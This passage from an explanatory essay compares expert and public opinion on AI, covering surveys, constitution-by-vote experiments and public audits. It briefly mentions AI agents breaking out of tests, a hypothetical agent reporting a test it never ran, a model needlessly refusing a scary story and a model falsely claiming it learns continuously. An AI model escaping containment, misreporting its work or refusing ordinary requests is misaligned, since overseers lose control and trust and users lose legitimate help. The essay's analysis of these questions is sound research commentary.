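| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

The widest gap is over personal benefit, and it may not reflect a disagreement. A machine-learning researcher who expects AI to help her and a call-centre worker who expects it to harm him may both be right. Among the public, 43% expected harm and a third said they were unsure, which together make up the 76% who didn't expect a benefit. Among experts, 15% expected harm.

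Opinions about jobs do conflict, since both groups were predicting the same future. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. But 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with only 33% of the public, and about three quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Perhaps experts were thinking of self-driving trucks, which most people had never seen, whereas both groups had used self-service tills.

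Few members of the public or experts expect AI to benefit elections or news, either. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that 9% of adults and 11% of experts expected a positive effect on elections, while 10% of adults and 18% of experts expected one on news. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Majorities of both groups also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

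Of the worries in the table, inaccurate information and bias come closest to bad behaviour by an AI. The public and experts differ by four points on inaccurate information and not at all on bias. This is good evidence that experts' optimism about AI doesn't come from thinking its faults are trivial. It's weaker evidence that both groups have the same faults in mind, because they may mean different things by bias. An expert may be thinking of a hiring program that rejects more women than men, and a member of the public may be thinking of a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics, as one of Banks's interviewees was.

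### Seventy-one possible futures

*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) covers many more topics. It compares survey answers from about 1,100 members of the public in Germany with those from 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". They rated how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

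The researchers converted the six-point scales to run from −100 to 100, so neighbouring answers are 40 points apart. The table shows only some of the statements.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: public / experts | Personal risk: public / experts | Overall value: public / experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| decides on medical treatments | 30 / 47 | 46 / 13 | −15 / 39 |
| acts according to moral concepts | −32 / 11 | 34 / 6 | −14 / 46 |
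| prefers certain groups of people | 13 / 67 | 38 / 62 | −33 / −59 |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −43 / −81 |
| Average of all 71 | 13 / 25 | 35 / 19 | −20 / −4 |

On average, experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and better overall than the public did. They also rated them as fairly useful (15), while the public rated them as slightly useless (−5). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The risk ratings differ by about 15 points, less than half the distance between two neighbouring answers, and experts' average overall rating was also slightly negative.

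The gap varies considerably from case to case. In 17 of the 71 cases, experts saw more personal risk than the public did. These include AI that supervises people's behaviour in public, writes news independently, knows everything about a person, or prefers certain groups of people. The public saw much more risk than experts in AI that flies planes, drives cars or decides on treatments. Experts thus seem more alarmed by surveillance, AI-written news and discrimination, and the public by machines that control something a person's life depends on. That would fit the older finding that lay people dread hazards they can't control, but the survey did not measure how much control people felt they had.

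### Do the groups weigh risk differently?

The researchers also estimated how much perceived risk and benefit affect the overall value people give AI. They first compared participants with one another, using each person's average ratings. Among members of the public who saw equal benefit, those who rated risk one step (40 points) higher rated AI's value about 14 points lower. Among experts, the difference was about 8 points. Rating benefit one step higher went with a value rating about 28 points higher for the public and 25 points higher for experts. Benefit therefore counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts.

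This suggests that the public is more sensitive to risk. But the researchers also compared the 71 statements with one another, using each group's average ratings, and the difference almost disappeared. With ratings expressed from −1 to 1, the formulas were:

Public: value = 0.014 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

Experts: value = −0.070 − 0.483 × risk + 0.795 × benefit

The public, for example, rated AI that decides on medical treatments at 0.459 for risk and 0.058 for benefit, which gives a predicted value of −0.18 under the public's formula. Experts rated the risk at 0.128 and the benefit at 0.551. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula raises the predicted value to 0.34, slightly above the 0.31 that the experts' own formula gives. This suggests that the groups disagree about medical AI almost entirely because they see different amounts of risk and benefit in it, rather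 than because they weigh the two differently.

We can't conclude that better information would make the public more favourable to AI. In the formulas, people's verdict on AI follows from their ratings of its risk and benefit, but people may start with a feeling about AI and choose ratings to match. Some evidence for this is that members of the public who saw more risk generally saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), a link that was much weaker among experts (−0.30). A technology can be both dangerous and useful, as cars are, so someone who rated the two qualities separately would have little reason to rate one lower because the other was high.

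The formulas also don't show what either group counts as risk, because participants decided for themselves what the word meant. For medical AI, an expert may have been thinking about the rate of wrong treatments, and a patient about having nobody to argue with. The researchers could have asked both groups how controllable, familiar or catastrophic each development was, as earlier psychometric studies did. Eriksson and colleagues asked Americans about similar qualities, including dishonesty and unnaturalness, but had no matching group of experts.

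### Odd answers

Some of the German ratings are hard to take literally. The public gave the destruction of humanity a value of −43, slightly better than the −46 it gave AI that decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals, but almost nobody can really believe that such AI is worse than human extinction.

Rushed answers may explain part of this. The survey asked five questions about each of 15 statements, or 75 ratings in all, and the typical member of the public finished it in under ten minutes, which is less than eight seconds per rating. The researchers describe the answers as emotional reactions more than careful judgments. Some participants may also have found extinction too far-fetched to rate as if it would happen, and so given an answer near the middle.

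The public's answers stayed closer to the middle than the experts'. The public's average values ranged from −66 (misuse by criminals) to 24 (better health), while the experts' ranged from −92 to 67. If the public generally gives less extreme answers, experts will look more enthusiastic about good developments and more alarmed by bad ones even where the two groups feel much the same. Each expert saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one, compared with more than 230 members of the public. Averages from such a small group vary more by chance, so the figures for a single statement are much less reliable than those for all 71.

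The ratings for AI that "acts according to moral concepts" may be more meaningful. Experts thought this would be good, while the public thought it unlikely and slightly bad. The survey did not ask for reasons, but some people might fear that a company would choose the morals, or think that only humans can be moral and a machine could only pretend.

### What people say about humanness

Interviews can provide some of those reasons. *Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) is a study, mostly by NIST researchers, based on interviews with 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts in the United States. Humanness and ethics were central ideas for both groups. Participants explained what AI is like by referring to "humanness", the traits that people think set humans apart from other intelligent beings. They brought up ethics when discussing the place of technology in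 society, mostly in relation to AI as something that people make and use.

Jensen and colleagues report that the two groups saw AI in similar ways but expressed their beliefs slightly differently. This is compatible with the wide gaps Pew found. A nurse and a programmer may agree that AI has no feelings and does what its makers built it to do, and still disagree about whether it will improve their working lives, because they expect different things of the makers. The interviews also suggest that experts, like the public, connect bad AI with the people behind it. Banks's interviewees often did so, and their remarks about users and programmers shouldn't be dismissed as a lay confusion.

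Interviews with 45 people can't show how common these ideas are, but they do give some reason to be cautious about surveys. If people judge AI partly by comparing it with humans, a statement such as "AI has a sense of responsibility" may sound reassuring to one person and absurd to another. The German public gave that statement a value of −15 and the experts gave it 7, but these values don't show how many participants in either group thought it absurd.

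### Which AI, and which experts?

According to *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, most people think of AI in terms familiar from daily life and mostly see it as positive, but those who consider its effects on society are much more sceptical. A poll that mentions the country may therefore get more negative answers than one about the respondent's own phone. Yet when Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, only 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. Perhaps people like the tools they already have and don't want many more.

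Experts' answers presumably also depend on which uses of AI they have in mind. A researcher who builds programs to detect tumours may think of those, while a retired teacher may think of his grandchildren using AI for homework. They would then give different answers even if they agreed about both uses.

The surveys also define experts differently. McClain and colleagues listed authors and presenters from 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and asked them to confirm that their work or research related to AI. The German team approached about 450 researchers, partly through its own contacts, and accepted anyone with more than a year in the field and at least basic knowledge of AI. Of its 119 experts, 62 described their knowledge as basic or themselves as "well-informed", so fewer than half claimed to be experts or recognised authorities. The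 Delphi study of AI risks was stricter than either survey and had experts rate the severity of a risk only if they knew the area.

The choice of which experts to survey matters because experts differ a lot among themselves. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. That 21-point gap is far larger than the four-point gap between experts as a whole and the public. A survey of industry experts alone would have found them much more trusting than the public, while a survey of university experts alone would have found them about as distrustful as the public.

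The high share of men among Pew's experts also explains part of the gap, but only a small part. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three quarters of those who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Women among the experts were also more positive than men in the general public (22%).

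Some of the remaining gap may come from who chooses to work on AI. People who expect a technology to do harm are less likely to work on it, and people whose salaries depend on it have a reason to think well of it. Experts also know things that the public doesn't. These surveys can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of self-selection and self-interest, so the experts' greater optimism isn't in itself evidence that the public is misinformed.

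### Few questions about conduct

Most of these questions concern what AI will cause or where people will use it. None of the 71 German statements describes a chatbot that invents a fact, flatters a user, insults someone or fails to do its task. The closest statements are broad, such as AI that prefers certain groups of people or that humans can no longer control. Pew's question about inaccurate information comes closer, but it measures how worried people are that this will happen to others. Someone can think it very wrong for a chatbot to invent a medical dose and still not worry much, because they expect doctors to check.

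The surveys ask about matters such as the future of the economy, so they can't show whether experts and the public would condemn the same acts. To find out, a pollster could describe an AI agent that reports a successful test it never ran, then ask both groups whether the agent did something wrong, how serious it was and who was responsible. The two groups might describe the act differently but think it equally serious, or experts might excuse it as a known limitation.

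Pew's survey came almost two years before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, and the German results appeared in April 2026, also before the disclosures. The pollsters therefore couldn't ask about these incidents, and their surveys can't show whether public concern rose afterwards. Rutgers found that half of US adults were worried about AI in July 2026, the month the disclosures began, but a single figure can't show a change. Gallup found a rise over a whole year in the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good, but we can't attribute that rise to the events of one summer.

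Psychometric research gives some reason to expect a reaction. Slovic observed that an accident can alarm people far more than its direct damage would suggest if they take it as a sign of worse to come. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Agents breaking out of a test could look like such a sign, because it suggests that even their makers can't control them. But many people may never have heard of the incidents, or may have blamed the companies without changing their minds about AI.

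A good test would be to ask new samples of the public and experts Pew's 2024 questions, and whether they had heard of the incidents. If concern had risen only among people who had heard of them, the disclosures would be a plausible cause, though people who follow AI news may differ from others in other ways. If concern had risen equally among people who hadn't, the rise would need another explanation, such as job losses or the spread of AI into hiring and credit.

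## What changes when the public sets or applies the rules?

A few projects have gone further than opinion polls and had non-experts write rules for a chatbot, rank its answers, or assess systems that governments use. Researchers then compared the results with experts' rules or ratings. Experts also chose the questions and decided what to do with the public's answers.

### A constitution by vote

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. A model produces two responses to the same request, an AI picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes the model more likely to give similar responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this with principles from the public.

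The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules, and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 initial examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes per person.

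The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped as irrelevant a statement that the AI should be up to date with current events. This was reasonable, because a constitution can't give a model new information, but it excluded a common complaint. Outdated answers were among the faults that ChatGPT users most often reported to Zhan and colleagues. The researchers also dropped a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because their chatbot had no means of doing so. An agent with access to email could report it, and people might well disagree about whether it should.

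To choose among the remaining statements, software divided participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

Score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.81. If 95% of one group agrees but only 50% of the other does, it is 0.48. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement would reach if slightly more than 85% of each group agreed.

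*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This objection is only partly fair, since a bare majority could not adopt a rule and the smaller group could block one. But the score protects only the groups the software finds. For example, twenty blind participants scattered across both groups could all vote against a rule and barely change its score.

The method also leaves out whatever the two groups disagree about. One example put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the public's constitution doesn't settle which should come first. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides, but people can easily agree that an AI should be respectful and kind. They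 are more likely to disagree when two good principles conflict, and the researchers left those conflicts to the model.

### What the public added and left out

The researchers kept 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, and combined them into 75 principles. By their count, the two lists shared about half their concepts. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, on accessibility for people with disabilities, and on what an AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

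Many of the public's principles are about being useful or pleasant, such as choosing the response that is "as smart as possible", "more convenient", friendly or easy to understand. These qualities are nearly the opposites of non-performance and discordance, the two central complaints in Banks's framework. Anthropic's list also includes being helpful and polite, so the difference is one of emphasis.

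Anthropic's list has more about goals an AI might have for itself, including power, self-preservation and self-replication. The public's list has rules against controlling or threatening humanity, but none about an AI copying or protecting itself, perhaps because few participants had thought of these possibilities.

The public's constitution also has no rule against an AI acting as if it were giving official medical or legal advice. One of the researchers' examples proposed such a rule, and Anthropic's constitution has similar ones, but presumably too few participants agreed. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for this omission. Someone who can't afford a doctor may want whatever advice is available, even if an expert might worry about a wrong dose.

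The overlap of about half applies only to the constitution Anthropic used in 2023. The company published a new version in January 2026, according to an update on its *Claude’s Constitution* (2023).

### When the rules met real requests

Huang and colleagues trained one model with the public's constitution and another with Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's constitution and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine areas, including disability.

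People who chatted with both models rated them about equally helpful. On harm, the models were 22 points apart on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The paper's text presents this as an advantage for Anthropic's constitution, but a table labels the same score "harmfulness", which would suggest the opposite. The gap is small either way, since a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons.

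Some individual answers differed more. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution answered no and described the evidence, while the other model answered that it had no view. The public's rules seem to have produced a better answer by most experts' standards too. This fits Anthropic's claim that public input can reveal what developers overlook when they design a model.

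But the public's rules also produced worse answers. One rule favours the response that is "least scary", and the model refused a request for a very scary story about death, a clear case of non-performance. Participants who voted for that rule were probably thinking of menacing chatbots rather than ghost stories, and might have voted differently if they had seen the refusal.

Another rule favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When the researchers asked whether the model could learn new things, it replied that it learns continuously and gets smarter with more data. The other model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. The first answer follows the rule about learning but misleads the user, so it conflicts with the public's rules about honesty. A user could easily believe that answer and even like it, though an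 engineer would notice the error at once.

These are single answers to questions that the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how often either model behaved this way. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow a particular principle. The constitution is the only planned difference between the two models, so it is a plausible cause of the lower bias, but we can't tell which rules were responsible.

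### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

People who see a model's actual answers are less likely to approve a rule without realising what it will do. In a project described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers to specific requests. The project followed pilot studies of similar size, which had informed some changes to the company's published rules for its models, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

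Each participant reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects where people might reasonably want different things. For each request, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

If the 80% agreement figure comes from comparing answers two at a time, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so a participant would typically have disagreed with the model on about one of the six pairs per request.

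Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Reddit users often complain about similar limits when a chatbot blocks something they consider harmless.

The 80% agreement rate may overstate support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. The model might often agree with people even without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the rules. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be little evidence that people support what the Spec says.

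Rankings also have to be turned into rules, and OpenAI tried two ways of doing this. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and tested which ones brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not show participants the proposed rules, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed that the rules fairly stated what they wanted.

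### Marking the public against the experts

In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), members of the public audited AI systems used in government. The paper reports 110 participants and 13 systems, though some of its tables give slightly different numbers. Each participant judged up to three systems, such as one that allocates housing funds or one that looks for fraud in immigration applications. They rated how risky a mistake would be, described possible consequences and overlooked factors, and chose which groups might suffer.

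The researchers also rated each system for the severity of the harm it might cause. Here are some of the results:

| Government system | Researchers' severity rating (1–5) | Participants' average risk rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 5 | 4.34 |
| Evaluating teaching materials | 1 | 4.00 |
| Allocating housing | 5 | 3.86 |
| Monitoring student performance | 2 | 3.22 |
| Optimising renewable energy | 2 | 3.13 |

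Participants generally saw more risk in the systems that the researchers considered more harmful, but the link was weak. For each extra point of severity, participants' risk ratings were only 0.14 points higher.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that a good auditor both detects errors and weighs values. The best evidence for this is that about 79% of participants agreed that AI should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities, and 74% disagreed that it should base decisions only on objective data. A housing program that treats everyone with the same income identically might pass a statistical test for bias, but many of these participants would presumably call it unfair if it ignored that an applicant uses a wheelchair and needs a ground-floor flat.

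The Americans who voted on Anthropic's rules, by contrast, wanted an AI to be as objective as possible. The two results can be compatible, because someone may want a chatbot to report the facts about housing policy impartially and still want a housing office to consider personal circumstances. But Jackson and colleagues' participants had watched a video about biased AI, passed a quiz on it, and read sample answers by a fictional social worker. This preparation may have made them more concerned about inequality.

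Their answers weren't entirely consistent either. While 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, about half also agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those needs. Some may have misread the second statement or been unsure what counted as a main goal.

The researchers compared participants' responses with their own list of vulnerable groups for each system. About 82% of responses named at least one group on the list, but on average participants named only about half of the listed groups. They often missed parents, older and younger people, and women or men, even where the researchers thought age or gender mattered. This gives some reason to have specialists check who might be harmed.

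Comparing participants' answers with the answer key can't show when the public has noticed something the experts missed, because every such case counts as a mistake. Participants sometimes named groups that weren't on any list, such as veterans, and the researchers called these "false positives". The two groups also disagreed about the system for evaluating teaching materials. The researchers gave it the lowest severity rating because they thought it unlikely to cause direct harm, but participants rated its risk among the highest. Participants may have misunderstood the system, or worried that a program would end up deciding what schools teach. Reading their written answers would be a better way to find out than comparing scores.

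### Complaints in borrowed words

Even when nobody gives people a list, experts may partly influence their complaints. In *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) studied what they call "ordinary AI ethics", meaning how people judge right and wrong as they encounter AI in daily life. They collected 368,359 English-language tweets about ChatGPT from February to June 2023. After removing duplicates and tweets that nobody engaged with, they used ChatGPT to sort the remaining 178,416 by topic.

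Two of the five main topics in the tweets contained criticism. "Ethics", with 13.59% of the tweets, covered bias, transparency and accountability, much as academic writing on AI does. "Concerns", with 28.25%, was more about ChatGPT's output, including invented citations, offensive language and banal writing, which has no subdomain of its own in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

Cohen and colleagues also looked at who wrote the 50 tweets with the most engagement in each topic. Academics and media commentators were prominent under "Ethics". The most common authors under "Concerns" were creative professionals and people the researchers couldn't assign to a profession, including laypeople. Tweets about ethics were fewer but typically drew more engagement. This suggests that experts' vocabulary spreads widely, so a member of the public who complains about "bias" may be repeating an expert category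 as well as describing an experience.

The division between the topics may be partly circular, because ChatGPT created and named them. A model trained on a lot of academic writing might label tweets "ethics" because they use academic terms, and the tweets under that label would then resemble academic ethics. The labels changed little when the researchers varied their instructions about jargon and content, which is some evidence against this circularity.

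The amount of criticism is also uncertain. The two topics make up about 42% of the tweets, but only 52% of the tweets under "Concerns" and 42% of those under "Ethics" had a negative tone, so negative tweets in these topics make up about 20% of the total. Even this figure doesn't show how common criticism was on Twitter, because the researchers had searched for tweets containing words such as "wrong", "fake", "dangerous", "great" and "impressed". They also didn't check whether the people tweeting had used ChatGPT.

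### Who takes part and who decides

People who avoid AI had little chance to influence Anthropic's experiment. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this filter because pilots without it produced a lot of spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But far fewer people may have both read about generative AI and discussed it recently. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and Jackson and colleagues removed anyone who failed the quiz on bias.

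The questions also gave people little chance to object to the use of AI itself. OpenAI's participants could rank four chatbot answers, but they couldn't use the ranking to say that nobody should ask a chatbot for such advice. Jackson and colleagues asked whom developers should focus on when building a system, which assumes that somebody will build it. Anthropic's format was more open, and one participant proposed that AI should not give advice at all, but too few others agreed for the proposal to become a rule.

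OpenAI then adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in its Model Spec. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political messages tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, though "control" is a strong word for a process in which the company can reject what people ask for.

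OpenAI had reasonable grounds for caution. A participant who sees one political message written for farmers may find it harmless, but can't see the effect of a campaign that sends millions of different messages to different voters. One sample request in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* was for an explicit novella about honeymooners in Santorini. A participant judging that request alone has little reason to think about children using the same chatbot, or about adults becoming emotionally dependent on it.

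But a company could reject almost anything it dislikes by citing risks that participants didn't consider. OpenAI could tell the same participants about the possible effects on elections and children, show them the proposed rules, and ask again. Some would probably change their minds. If most still wanted the more permissive rules, the company might be right to refuse, but it could no longer say that people had judged without knowing the risks.
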